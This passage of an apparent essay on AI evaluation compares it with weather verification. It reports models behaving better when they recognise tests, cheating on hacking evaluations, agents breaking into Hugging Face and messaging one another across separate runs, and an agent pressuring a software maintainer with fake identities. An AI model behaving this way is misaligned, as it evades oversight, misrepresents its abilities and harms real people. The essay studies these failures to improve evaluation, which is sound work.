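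A model's behaviour may depend as much on what it thinks a test is for as on whether it notices the test. Zhuang and Aranguri (2026), in *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal*, ran Qwen3-32B 500 times on each of 55 harmful requests, chosen because they often made the model mention tests. It complied 57.3% of the time when the model reasoned that a request was a test of its abilities, and 25.2% of the time when it reasoned that the request was a test of its safety. A simple count of how often the model mentions tests would combine these two cases. They also inserted remarks of both kinds into the model's reasoning to see whether the remarks caused the difference, but the paper is inconsistent about the direction of that effect, so the observed gap is the more dependable result.

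Experiments that suppress awareness are hard to interpret too. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal Through Neuron-Level Intervention* (Feng, Minegishi and colleagues, 2026) identified neurons in the model QwQ-32B that were unusually active or inactive when it mentioned a test. Holding these neurons at their normal level nearly eliminated such mentions, and the model also refused fewer harmful requests. This drop in refusals does not show that the model had refused because it knew it was in a test. The missing mentions explained only 4–10% of the drop, and about half of it arose because the same neurons also contribute directly to refusing. When Feng and colleagues preserved that contribution, the model refused more often again while still rarely mentioning tests. Awareness that the model did not mention could explain at most 39–47% of the drop.

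These results make it unlikely that an evaluator could use a single awareness score to estimate how far off a test result is. Nayan and colleagues compared six measures across their models and found a clear relationship in only one of the 15 pairs. Models that were good at spotting tests were less easily swayed by the framing of a harmful request, but their skill at spotting tests was unrelated to how strongly a probe could detect the difference between tests and non-tests inside them.

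### Why more runs don't help

Suppose a model would take some harmful action in 60% of real cases. It recognises 95% of tests, and when it does, it takes the action only 10% of the time. An evaluator will measure a rate of

0.95 × 10% + 0.05 × 60% = 12.5%

With four runs, the exact 95% interval includes the true rate of 60% whatever the result, so four runs are too few to mislead anyone badly. After 1,000 runs with 125 harmful actions, the interval is 10.5% to 14.7%. The additional runs have made the evaluator confident in an estimate of 12.5%, about a fifth of the true rate.

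In general, if the true rate is *p*, the model recognises a share *r* of tests, and its rate in those tests is *q*, the error is

r × (q − p)

which here is 0.95 × (10% − 60%) = −47.5 percentage points. The number of runs doesn't appear in the formula. Trying different harnesses and prompts helps only if the model fails to recognise some of them as tests.

An evaluator might discard the runs in which the model mentions a test. Suppose the model does this in 27% of runs, about the rate for GPT-5.2 in the scheming tests. The remaining runs are the 68% of the original total in which the model recognised the test without saying so and the 5% in which it didn't recognise it. If silent recognition has the same effect on behaviour as stated recognition, discarding the 27% raises the measured rate only from 12.5% to 13.4%.

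OpenAI used a filter of this kind on its simulation of coding work. Astra received 53% fewer serious misbehaviour flags than GPT-5.6 Sol over all tasks, and about 57% fewer on tasks where neither model voiced awareness of being tested. Voiced awareness therefore probably doesn't explain Astra's advantage, though unvoiced awareness still could.

The evaluator could also try to solve the equation for the true rate:

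p = (measured rate − r × q) / (1 − r)

This gives the right answer of 60% in the example, but only if the inputs are extremely accurate, because dividing by 0.05 multiplies every error by 20. If the evaluator thinks the model acts in 11% of recognised tests instead of 10%, the estimate falls to 41%.

### How worried should evaluators be?

The drop from 60% to 10% is invented, and real distortions may be much smaller. If a model behaves the same way after it recognises a test, *q* equals *p* and the error is zero, even if it recognises every test. Anthropic writes in its safety report on Claude Sonnet 5 that the model's internal activity largely distinguishes tests from real use, but that this awareness has so far had "only modest behavioral effects".

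Even so, evaluators have sometimes decided they couldn't rely on their results. Anthropic withheld full results for Claude Haiku 4.5 from scenarios meant to tempt it into blackmail, murder or framing someone. The model's output had often mentioned being in a test, and Anthropic suspected that the model also recognised tests when its output didn't mention them (quoted in Willison, 2025). *Where we are on evaluation awareness* reports that Apollo Research, which tests models for deception and sabotage, could not fully complete its assessment of Claude Opus 4.6 for a similar reason.

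Apollo later tested Astra and found stated awareness of being tested in 41% of samples at one high level of reasoning effort and 51% at the maximum. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it saw were not substantial evidence either way, partly because it had only three days for testing. This seems right, because Astra could plausibly have behaved well either because it usually does or because it recognised the test. High awareness doesn't show that it behaves worse in real use.

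The dispute over one of OpenAI's tests is similar. OpenAI gave models very difficult hacking problems and planted a forbidden shortcut alongside them. Sol mounted a substantial attack on the shortcut in 55.4% of runs, and Astra never did. The forum post *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious* objects that the setup is contrived and that Astra reasoned about grading in at least half the runs. OpenAI replies that this reasoning was largely about whether the problem was deliberately impossible. A model can know it is in a test without knowing the shortcut is a trap. Astra also left the shortcut alone in the runs where it wrote nothing about grading, so what it wrote in the others can't be the whole explanation.

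Recognising a test probably distorts results on capability less than results on conduct. A model can refuse a harmful request because it thinks someone is watching, but knowing that a well-defended network is a test doesn't give it the ability to break in. Astra's successes on Zero Energy would still be successes even if it had recognised the test every time. The main exception is cheating, as when OpenAI's models stole test solutions from Hugging Face.

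A failure is more ambiguous, because a model that takes a hacking task for a test of its safety may refuse to attempt it. A score sheet that lists only successes will make that refusal look like inability. Evaluators therefore need to check that a model made a serious attempt before they claim it lacks a capability.

### Making tests look real

Making tests harder to recognise can work very well for ordinary conversation. OpenAI's detector flagged simulated conversations about as rarely as real ones, because the simulations began with openings that people had written for their own purposes.

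Simulations are harder to disguise from coding agents. Astra's output referred to being tested in 9.6% of simulated coding tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol and 0.76% in the original records. Some of the gap between the simulated and original runs may reflect differences between models, since several models produced the original records. OpenAI puts more weight on its side-by-side comparison of real and simulated runs, in which the judge misidentified which was which 42.6% of the time, fairly close to the 50% expected by chance.

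Replayed conversations can also keep traces of the model that first took part in them. Li and colleagues replaced up to the last nine messages with new ones, but the original model still affected how real the conversation seemed.

Adding realistic details may be less useful than choosing a believable task. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* examined open models in scenarios that tempt an AI agent to misbehave. The models' awareness of being tested depended much more on whether the task was plausible than on how realistic the surrounding scenario was. Elaborate fake emails may do little to hide a test if no company would ask an AI system to do the job they describe.

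Evaluators can also estimate the distortion by varying how realistic a test looks. *Probe-Rewrite-Evaluate* rewrites test prompts to look more like real use while keeping their meaning, then compares a model's answers to the two versions. Rewording can change answers for other reasons, so evaluators should also try paraphrases that look no more realistic than the original, as a control. When Nayan and colleagues gave 36 models neutral paraphrases of questions about whether they were under oversight, 13 became significantly less accurate.

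Dangerous capability evaluations are difficult to disguise. Few ordinary users ask for help with a pathogen or an attack on a power station, so there are few real conversations to replay. A blunt request for such help may also look like a test. Trials with human participants probably avoid much of this problem. In the laboratory trial with novices, participants were really trying to grow cells and asked the models for help in their own words.

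### What would an independent reference be?

Meteorologists also deal with faulty measurements. Wind can carry rain past a gauge, so it collects too little. If a sheltered gauge beside it collects 10% more, meteorologists can correct the old readings. This works because the same rain reaches both places and the sheltered gauge doesn't have the same fault. More readings from the exposed gauge would not have revealed the problem.

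For an AI model, the equivalent would be a record of how it behaves when it has no reason to suspect a test. Real use after release is the closest available substitute. Williams and colleagues already apply the same grader before and after release, and a developer could extend this to ordinary tests. The developer would need to use similar requests in both settings, because traditional tests use unusually difficult prompts and would give different rates even if the model never recognised a test. People should also check a sample of the results by hand to catch the grader's mistakes.

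Like deployment simulation, this would work for common behaviours such as inventing facts but would be much less useful for dangerous capabilities. Records of blocked misuse and incident investigations would help, though they cover only the cases somebody noticed. OpenAI now monitors all of Astra's tool use, inside the company and among customers. This monitoring could become a good reference for how Astra behaves when it isn't being tested.

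Evaluators can also practise on models whose distortion they already know. Montoya and colleagues trained their coding models to behave differently in tests, so they knew that the difference was there. Anyone proposing a correction for evaluation awareness could first check whether it recovers the known difference in such a model. A correction that fails this check is probably not worth using elsewhere, although one that passes might still fail on a model that learned on its own to treat tests differently.

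Even a good correction may not last. An exposed gauge can have much the same fault for years, but developers replace their models every few months, and training can change how models respond to tests. Feng and colleagues found that the open model OLMo 3 voiced awareness at similar rates after the first two stages of training that followed its basic language training, but at a substantially higher rate after the final stage, which used reinforcement learning.

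## What changes when models, developers and users adapt to results?

Forecasts and their verification scores don't change the weather, but AI evaluation results can change both later models and the outcomes evaluators are trying to predict. Developers see the scores and train their next model with them in mind, and a model may reach a high score in a way nobody planned. Companies add safeguards after an alarming result, and attackers get better tools. Any of these changes can make a later finding an unreliable test of an earlier claim about a model.

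### Training towards the test

Auditors call the basic problem Goodhart's law. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) explains that when a metric becomes a compliance target, people optimise for the metric instead of the outcome it was meant to capture.

*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) distinguishes two ways that training can adapt a model to a test. In "benchmaxxing", a developer writes practice tasks similar to the test, tunes the model to the answer format, or guesses what the grader rewards, but keeps the test questions out of training. In "benchleaking", the questions, answers or hidden checks get into the training data, so the model can score by recall. A model that reproduces a test question word for word, without having it in the prompt, has almost certainly trained on it. Benchmaxxing is harder to prove, but one sign is a high score that falls when somebody rewrites the tasks.

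The MaxxBench test makes small changes to familiar coding tasks, such as requiring lowercase filenames. These changes lowered DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's score by 13.3 percentage points and Kimi K3.1 Pro's by 15.8. Lowercase filenames hardly make programming more difficult, so part of the original scores probably reflected familiarity with the tasks. The drop alone doesn't show whether the models had memorised the original answers or were familiar with the tasks in some other way, since either could lower scores on altered versions.

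Test information can reach a model even if the training data is clean. *BAITBENCH* (2026), a study of shortcuts in machine-learning tasks, lists repeated use of the same held-out test as one way this happens. Suppose a developer saves 20 checkpoints, each of which would solve half of all tasks of some kind, and tests each once on 100 such tasks. Luck gives the scores a standard deviation of 5 points, so the best of the 20 will score about 59% on average. If the developer picks that checkpoint and publishes its score, the score will overstate the checkpoint's ability by about 9 points, even with clean training data. The real error is usually smaller, because checkpoints of one model tend to succeed and fail on the same tasks.

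A high score in programming helps to sell a model, but developers can have an incentive to score low on dangerous capabilities, because a high score in virology brings expensive safeguards and delay. A developer who chose the lowest-scoring of the 20 checkpoints would report about 41%. Training a model to refuse the exact requests in a known safety test would also lower its score, even though differently worded requests might still work. An outsider who sees only the final score can't detect either practice.

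Meteorologists have run into the same problem with AI weather models. Verifiers used to calculate a score after the forecast, but many AI models now learn by optimising that score. More than 200 experts discussed the consequences at a workshop in October 2025. The World Meteorological Organization's account of the workshop, *Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence Weather Prediction* (2025), warns that training on some scores leads to forecasts that are too smooth, and training on others to forecasts with too much rain.

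Smoothing a forecast can lower its average squared error. Suppose a storm is equally likely to bring a town 40 millimetres of rain or miss it. A forecast of 40 millimetres has an average squared error of 800. A forecast of 20 has an average squared error of 400, the lowest possible, even though the town certainly won't get 20 millimetres. When Storm Ciarán hit Europe in November 2023, AI models generally got its track right but failed to capture its strongest winds.

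Bröcker, Driscoll and colleagues (2026) cite that case in *Verification of AI–based environmental forecasting systems* and ask whether it is circular to train a model on one scoring rule and then judge it by the same rule. A different score could expose faults that training ignored, but they wonder whether it would put the model at an unfair disadvantage. They see a similar conflict over test data, because a standard data set makes comparisons fair but encourages developers to overfit to it. This conflict is easier to resolve for dangerous capabilities, where finding out what a model can do matters much more than being fair to it, so evaluators should prefer tasks and graders that the developer has never used.

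Weather verifiers also get new test data without having to create it. Next winter's weather is in nobody's training data, so a model that has overfitted to past winters will do worse on it. To test models on unseen data, AI evaluators have to write new tasks, keep them private and replace them after use.

### Successes by an unintended route

Even on a private test, a recorded success may not show the capability the test is named after. AISI uses "cheating" for an out-of-scope or rule-breaking action that serves as a shortcut to the goal, whether or not the model intends to deceive anyone. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model checked for cheating in the institute's hacking tests attempted it in some runs. The Decoder gives rates from 7.8% of runs for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4 (67 of 475). The true rates may be higher, because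 AISI's automated monitor can miss cases.

Asking the models is not a reliable way to detect cheating. They described their attempts to cheat as wrong less than half the time, and they often didn't mention them in their written reasoning. AISI therefore also reads transcripts by hand. To the best of its knowledge, no cheating has gone undetected in its published results.

A small amount of undetected cheating distorts results most on hard tasks. Suppose that 2% of runs end in a false success. If the model genuinely solves a task in 50% of runs, one in 26 recorded successes is false. If it genuinely solves the task in 1% of runs, two in three are false, and if the task is impossible, all of them are. One genuine success proves that a model can do a task, but a first success is most likely to be false on the tasks where it would be the biggest news.

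METR (2026) found more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested in the same harness. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. Its time horizon depended on how METR treated such runs:

| Treatment of cheating runs | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
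| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

Each way of scoring the cheating runs can distort the estimate. Counting them as failures could make Sol look too weak, because it might have solved some of the tasks honestly. Discarding them left METR with no data for several long tasks, which matter most to the estimate. Long tasks were already scarce, with only five of the 228 meant to take 16 hours or more, according to The Decoder. More runs would have narrowed the intervals but wouldn't have shown which row of the table to believe.

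METR considered none of the three figures robust. It still judged, based on other test scores that OpenAI had shared and the long-term trend in AI capabilities, that Sol was not far ahead of other models. In effect, METR used a reference forecast in place of its own failed observation.

The break-in at Hugging Face also started with models trying to cheat on a test. OpenAI (2026) first described it as an extreme effort to reach a narrow testing goal. The test had 898 hacking tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a fuller account from August, reports that 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with one another were among those 198.

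Most of the agents had already found the answer by cheating. They kept going because they had read online that the grader would also check how they got the answer. OpenAI's version of the grader made no such check, so the break-in didn't improve the agents' scores. A score sheet would have credited the agents with tasks they hadn't solved and left out an attack on a real company, which was much stronger evidence of hacking ability than the test could have provided.

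The agents had also found a way to leave messages for one another, so runs that OpenAI had set up as separate were sharing discoveries and dividing up work. If the results of every pair of runs had a correlation of 0.5, 100 runs would give about as much information as two independent ones. The agents also worked as a group and pooled their computing power, so their results are poor evidence of what one agent could do alone.

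OpenAI's August account makes the incident weaker evidence than it first seemed against the company's July 9 statement that GPT-5.6 Sol could not carry out complete attacks on hardened targets by itself. An internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release drove the main break-in. Sol's part was smaller, though its agents did repeat one of the exploits and copy some private test data.

AISI discovered an incident of its own on July 28, 2026. It had run a hacking challenge 122 times with seven models and had given them internet access so that they could download tools. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents in 10 of the runs took 19 unsanctioned actions aimed at real people and organisations. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used fake identities to pressure its maintainer. The maintainer refused, and AISI has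 found no resulting harm.

Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, in 9 of its 43 runs. The exact interval for its rate, about 10% to 36%, assumes that the runs were independent, but later agents found and used accounts and material that an earlier one had left online. Some runs also had a faulty prompt that led the agent to believe the task had no permitted solution. This can't be the whole cause, since agents sometimes behaved the same way with correct instructions. AISI writes that it can't yet estimate how likely such behaviour is in other settings.

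These incidents differ too much to be added together into a rate of "AI escapes". According to Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, OpenAI's agents got out of a closed environment, earlier tests by Anthropic and Meta were accidentally connected to the internet, and AISI had deliberately allowed access. Ciaran Martin, former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told the magazine that the common failure was a lack of monitoring.

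A meteorologist might have a similar problem with a rain gauge within reach of a lawn sprinkler. The gauge would contain real water that wasn't rain, and somebody would have to inspect the site to find out. AI evaluators have a harder job because measuring more carefully can make their problem worse, while it wouldn't extend the sprinkler's reach. In OpenAI's incident, most of the trouble came from agents that used a very large amount of reasoning. Evaluators also need to allow a lot of reasoning to bring out a model's best performance, which makes a failure more convincing but can make a success less convincing.

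Better tests can reduce the problem. OpenAI is expanding its use of graders that assess how a model completed a task and reward it for stopping when a task is broken. AISI is adding checks that every task can be solved by the intended route. OpenAI also found that using the public ChatGPT's harness (its instructions and software) could make its models more than 100 times less likely to attack the infrastructure around the test.

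### Warnings that prevent what they predict

Suppose forecasters warn that a storm surge will kill hundreds of people in a coastal town. The town evacuates and nobody dies. The forecast of deaths looks wrong, although it may have been right about what would have happened without the evacuation. Verifiers can still check the surge forecast, because the evacuation didn't change the height of the water.

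Researchers study this effect as performative prediction, in which making a prediction can change reality. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, gives the example of customers who alter their finances to suit a model that predicts credit risk. In the survey's notation, a predictive model with parameters θ leads to a distribution of cases

D(θ)

once people start using it. Standard verification treats D as the same for every θ. That is reasonable for rain, but not for the harm that follows a warning.

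Some predictions bring about what they predict. If doctors withhold treatment from patients a model predicts will die, more of those patients will die. Other predictions lead people to prevent the predicted outcome, and *Evaluating and Correcting Performative Effects of Decision Support Systems* (2024) points out that this is often their purpose. For example, an alarm in an intensive care unit is meant to alert staff in time to prevent the predicted emergency.

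Warnings about AI models are meant to work like the alarm. Imagine an evaluator who judges the risk of 100 models perfectly, and developers who add safeguards to the riskier half:

| Rating | Models | Chance of serious misuse without safeguards | Safeguards | Chance as released | Expected incidents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High risk | 50 | 40% | Cut the risk by 90% | 4% | 2 |
| Low risk | 50 | 5% | None | 5% | 2.5 |

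The evaluator predicted 20 incidents among the high-risk models if nobody acted, and about two happened. The low-risk models caused slightly more incidents than the high-risk ones. A verifier who knew only the ratings and the incidents would conclude that the evaluator couldn't tell dangerous models from harmless ones. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (2023) makes the same point about medicine, where a model that separates high-risk from low-risk patients less well after doctors start using it may have helped patients.

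Using Foster and Hart's method to recalibrate the forecasts would make matters worse. Readers would replace 40% with the observed 4%, and a developer who believed the new number might drop the safeguards and bring the risk back to 40%. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) warns of the same problem in hospitals, where a model retrained on patients who did well because of an intervention can underestimate the risk to later patients who don't receive it.

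OpenAI's response to the Hugging Face incident will be hard to assess for this reason. The company called the incident a "warning shot". It paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release, kept its largest planned training run on hold, and began to require monitoring of written reasoning whenever models at Sol's level or above use tools in reinforcement learning or tests. If 2027 passes without a similar incident, that alone won't show whether the new controls worked or the original incident depended on an unusual combination of impossible tasks and weak safeguards.

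A forecaster could abuse this argument by answering every false alarm with "the warning worked". To prevent that, an evaluator can make a conditional claim, such as "without safeguards, this model would complete the attack in at least half of runs", and check it in a closed test with the safeguards off. The result, like the height of a storm surge, doesn't depend on how people respond to the warning. Amazon's study of weapons planning came close to this by measuring the company's model before and after adding safeguards.

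A test of that kind still can't show how many people would have tried to misuse the model. Records of blocked attempts can help, because if safeguards prevented 18 serious incidents, the records should show some attempts. An absence of attempts would suggest that the warning overestimated the threat, unless the safeguards had deterred attackers from trying.

### Old records and new models

Even a perfect record of past claims describes only past models. Over two years, a time horizon that doubles every 196 days grows about 13-fold, and one that doubles every 3.6 months grows about 100-fold. A forecaster who was well calibrated on the older models may not be on the new ones. Recent models, for example, exceeded AISI's own trend for hacking tasks. AISI also found that raising the limit on computing power in a test changes how fast the best models appear to improve, so a trend measured under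 one limit can't fairly be scored under another.

Results can go out of date even when the model stays the same. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) describes a test in which GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5% of software flaws of a common type. When another team gave the same model better tools, it exploited 71% on the first attempt and all of them with several attempts.

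Developers have tried to leave room for such surprises by testing for an easier skill they expect to appear before the dangerous one. Barnett and Thiergart object that the gap between the two may be smaller than expected, or that both may appear at once if they have a common cause. Even if the easier skill always came first in past models, that is only weak evidence that it will come first in a model trained in a new way.

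Users change as well. CSIS stresses that the same model poses different risks when used by a novice, an expert or a well-equipped organisation, because each needs different help. It recommends a new assessment whenever a model's performance changes materially. The GPT-4 Turbo case suggests that evaluators should also reassess an unchanged model when the tools around it improve or its users become more skilled.

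### Which evaluations can be rerun?

Weather services have a similar problem each time they upgrade a forecasting model, since the old model's record is a poor guide to the new one. They deal with it by running the new model on past dates, starting from conditions at the time, and comparing these "reforecasts" with the weather that followed. A new model can then have many years of forecasts to check.

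AI weather models are harder to verify because they have learned from past weather, so only years left out of their training give a fair test. Bröcker and colleagues warn that evaluations of these models have covered a few years at best, which is short compared with the timescales of the atmosphere. They suggest retrospective analyses as one way to lengthen the record.

An evaluator could run today's dangerous capability tasks, harness and graders on models from earlier years. If the new test flagged the old models that later turned out to be dangerous and cleared the others, there would be some reason to trust it. Old models also can't have trained on a test that didn't exist yet, whereas a new model may well have trained on an old test.

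How practical this is depends on the evaluation:

| Evaluation | Can it be rerun on old models? | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Questions with automatic grading | Yes, cheaply | The developer may have withdrawn the model |
| Simulated networks | Yes | Someone has to preserve the network and its starting state |
| Replayed conversations | Partly | Files and search results have changed since |
| Laboratory trials with novices | Hardly ever | Each one needs new participants and months of work |

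The most interesting models can be the hardest to access. OpenAI deactivated the research model behind the Hugging Face break-in and restricted researchers' access to it. This is sensible for security, but it makes it hard to check whether a new test would have flagged the model.

Evaluators can reread old transcripts when they can't rerun the model. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that AISI scanned about 40,000 past transcripts for similar behaviour after its incident. Anthropic searched its own records for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million transcripts that the search flagged. The review found the four incidents that Anthropic already knew about and no others as serious. Finding four out of four is encouraging, but the exact 95% confidence interval for the detection rate extends down to 40%.

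OpenAI came closer to a reforecast when it ran its current monitoring system on records of the break-in. It concluded that the system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face. However, OpenAI had used what it learned from the incident to make its monitors better at catching that kind of behaviour. If the current system includes those improvements, the test is like testing a weather model on a storm from its training data. A fairer test would use an incident that nobody had studied while improving the monitor.

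Running a new test on old models can make up for small samples and separate a change in the test from a change in the models. But for most old models, nobody knows whether a determined attacker could have used them to cause serious harm, so there is no known outcome to compare the new test's result with. Newer models are also generally better at recognising tests, so a test that worked well on older models may fail on them.

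The few models whose real-world behaviour is known are therefore especially valuable. In September 2026, AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. Mythos 5 would be useful to add to that comparison, because AISI knows what it did on the real internet. If Mythos 5 didn't behave similarly in the simulations, a low rate for another model would not be very reassuring.

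## When is one run enough to act on, and how should it be reported?

A developer with one test result and a release date has to decide on safeguards long before anyone can verify what the result implies. Similarly, a road crew has to decide whether to salt the roads before it knows whether they will freeze. Meteorologists analyse such choices with the cost-loss model, which shows how likely a harm must be before protection is worth its cost.

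### The cost-loss model

Suppose it costs $2,000 to salt a road, and salting prevents accidents that would cost $100,000 if the road froze. Call the cost of protection C, the loss it prevents L, and the probability of ice *p*. The crew pays C if it salts, and pL on average if it doesn't. Salting is cheaper when

p > C/L

Here C/L is 2%, so the crew should salt whenever the chance of ice is above 2%. If salt prevented only half the loss, that threshold would be 4%.

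The same forecasts can be valuable to one person and useless to another. Take the made-up year of rain forecasts in *Forecast verification* and a builder who can cover some materials for C or lose L if rain falls on them uncovered. The table shows the builder's total expense for the year, as a multiple of L:

| C/L | Cover every day | Never cover | Cover when forecasters announce rain |
|---|---|---|---|
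| 2% | 7.3 | 105 | 25.4 |
| 30% | 109.5 | 105 | 59 |
| 80% | 292 | 105 | 119 |

The forecasts were right on 83% of days, but a builder with a C/L of 2% should ignore them and cover the materials every day, because rain fell after 9.4% of the dry forecasts. Rain fell after 68% of the wet forecasts, so the forecasts save money only for builders whose C/L is between 9.4% and 68%.

For a developer with a C/L of 2%, a test that clears models is useful only if fewer than 2% of the cleared models would cause the harm.

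### From a success in a test to harm

The *p* in this model is the probability of harm, not of success in a test. To get from one to the other, the evaluator has to estimate what else must happen. For a model that can break into a simulated network, the estimates might be:

| Step | Chance, if the earlier steps have happened |
|---|---|
| The skill works on a real, defended network | 30% |
| Somebody makes a serious attempt before defences improve | 30% |
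| The attack does damage on the scale of L | 50% |

These invented figures multiply to 4.5%, which is above 2%, so one genuine success could justify protection if an attacker could repeat it. But if the chance of a serious attempt were 10%, the product would be 1.5% and protection would cost more than it saved. More test runs wouldn't help anyone choose between 10% and 30%, because the chance of a serious attempt depends on attackers, not on the model.

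The evaluator should estimate the probability of each step given the earlier steps. For example, attackers may be more likely to try once they know that the model works on real networks, and an evaluator who ignores this will underestimate the risk. The evaluator should also count only the harm that safeguards on this model would prevent, which is less if attackers can already do the same thing with another company's model.

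### How many failures would be reassuring?

After *n* failures in a row, the highest success rate that fits, with 95% confidence, is

1 − 0.05^(1/n)

One failure gives 95%, which is hardly reassuring. It takes 149 failures to bring this limit below 2%. (The intervals for single runs given earlier leave 2.5% at each end instead of 5% at one end. By that stricter standard it takes 183.)

A 2% limit on the success rate is the right target when each success is itself harmful, as when a coding agent deletes a customer's data. Fewer failed attempts are enough if only some successes lead to harm, but many more are needed if an attacker can keep trying.

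| Share of successes that lead to harm | Failures needed if the attacker tries once | Failures needed if the attacker tries ten times |
|---|---|---|
| All | 149 | 1,483 |
| Half | 74 | 734 |
| One in five | 29 | 285 |
| 4.5% | 6 | 51 |

The last column assumes that the ten attempts are independent and that one success is enough for the attacker.

Even 1,483 failures would be reassuring only about the setup that produced them. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that models solved about 8% of the tasks only after the token limit rose from 10 million to 50 million. An evaluator who stopped each run at 10 million tokens could have recorded any number of failures on tasks that the models could solve with the higher limit.

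McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, tested up to 12 models on seven benchmarks and found that newer models usually did better at large compute budgets, solving harder tasks and solving them more reliably. A budget large enough for last year's model may therefore hide more of what this year's model can do. The paper also warns that a score may stop rising because of a time limit or a cap on turns, even if the model could have gone further.

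### One run, worked through

Suppose a developer gives a new model one run on a hard simulated network, and it breaks in. Its predecessor failed all ten runs in the same setup. If the two models were equally good, the only success in 11 runs would still come from the new one 9% of the time, so the difference could be luck.

The chance that the new model will succeed again depends partly on what the evaluator believed before the run. Statisticians call this belief a prior, and a simple way to write one down is as imaginary runs. With *a* imaginary successes and *b* imaginary failures, the estimated success rate after *s* successes in *n* real runs is

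(a + s) / (a + b + n)

An evaluator who starts with one imaginary success and one imaginary failure treats every success rate as equally likely. The evaluator can then add the predecessor's ten failures to *b*, counting them fully if the new model is probably much like the old one and less if its training was very different.

| Weight of each old failure | Estimate before the run | Estimate after the success | 95% range | Chance of at least one success in ten more attempts |
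|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 67% | 16% to 99% | 98% |
| One-fifth | 25% | 40% | 7% to 81% | 93% |
| Full | 8% | 15% | 2% to 38% | 71% |

The estimate after the success could be from 15% to 67%, depending on the prior. The prior matters much less if an attacker has ten attempts, because they would probably succeed at least once in all three cases.

Multiplying by the 4.5% from the earlier steps gives the chance of serious harm:

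| Weight of each old failure | Attacker tries once | Attacker tries ten times | Attacker tries ten times, if the test run had failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.0% | 4.4% | 3.8% |
| One-fifth | 1.8% | 4.2% | 3.2% |
| Full | 0.7% | 3.2% | 2.0% |

If attackers get only one attempt, the decision depends on the prior, because the three estimates fall on both sides of the 2% threshold. If they get ten, the developer should add safeguards whichever prior is right.

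The last column shows that this would have been true even if the run had failed, since the lowest figure is 2.05% before rounding, so the run couldn't have changed the decision. The new model would have had to fail 12, 10 or 2 times in a row, depending on the prior, to bring the estimate below 2%. These numbers are lower than the 51 in the earlier table because they are based on the best estimate rather than a cautious upper limit. Strictly, the cost-loss model uses the best estimate, but the upper limit is a sensible alternative when people can't agree on a prior.

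Somebody should read the record of the run before anyone acts on it, because an unexpected success is more likely to be false. Suppose 2% of the runs that would otherwise fail end in a false success. The chance that this success is false is then about 2% for the evaluator who ignored the old failures and about 18% for the one who gave them full weight.

Other doubts are real but hard to put a number on, so it is better to describe them in words and give their likely direction:

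- **Harness.** A better harness would probably raise the new model's success rate. It might also have allowed the old model to succeed, which would make the gap between them smaller than it looks.
- **Task.** One network reveals little about others. The 30% chance that the skill works on a real network is a guess, and only tests on more networks can improve it.
- **Test recognition.** The new model's success stands even if it recognised the test, but the old model may have refused to try. Its transcripts should show whether it did.

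The three evaluators could easily settle their disagreement about the prior with ten more runs. They would put the chance of at least three successes in those runs at 91%, 69% and 23%, and the results would show which forecast was closest.

### A form for reporting a run

A reader who learns only that "the new model solved the task" can't redo any of this reasoning. A short form would make it possible. It extends the list of things to record for a pool of threshold judgements, so that it also covers the runs themselves. Here it is, filled in for the invented case by the evaluator who gave each old failure one-fifth weight:

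| Entry | Invented case |
|---|---|
| Runs, and how the evaluator chose them | One run, planned as one. No run discarded |
| Setup | Exact checkpoint, harness and version of the network. 100 million tokens, safeguards off, start outside the network |
| Reference | The previous model failed 10 of 10 in the same setup |
| Interval, and what it covers | 2.5% to 100%, for repeat runs of this task in this setup only |
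| Claim | 69% chance of at least three successes in the next ten runs, by March 31, 2027 |
| Verifying observation | Those ten runs, carried out by an institute that didn't make the forecast |
| Signs of test recognition | The model called the network "simulated" twice. It made a serious attempt and took no shortcut |

The claim is about the test because ten more runs can check it. The 4.2% chance of harm is hard to check, so the claim leaves it out, but the developer should still record that figure because the decision about safeguards depends on it.

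The setup entry includes the network's version because, as Costa argues, a dated forecast is a claim about one version of a measuring system. If a task has the model submit answers, the entry should also state how many it may submit and whether it learns which are right. McFadyen and colleagues found that repeated submissions improved scores on every benchmark where they studied the effect.

Most of these entries have precedents. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, propose 28 criteria for reporting chemical and biological benchmark tests, including that developers should give the number of runs, a measure of uncertainty, the exact model version, and the results that would have changed their conclusion. In one invented example, a developer gives two government institutes a list of five warning signs before testing and promises to raise the model's risk level if at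 least three appear. This commitment makes it harder to move the threshold after seeing the scores.

The STREAM criteria also cover things the short form leaves out, such as how long the safety team had to consider the results and whether its members disagreed. They include a prediction of near-term performance, but developers may give it in words alone. A prediction that performance "may improve" would be as hard to score as OpenAI's "cannot rule out", so the short form adds a probability, a deadline and a named observation. It also adds signs that the model recognized the test, which aren't in the STREAM checklist.

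*Audit Cards* (2025) would add who carried out the evaluation and what access they had. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a post from Canada's innovation ministry (ISED), would add any conflict of interest. Both seem worthwhile, particularly when a developer tests its own model.

### What NIST AI 800-3 adds

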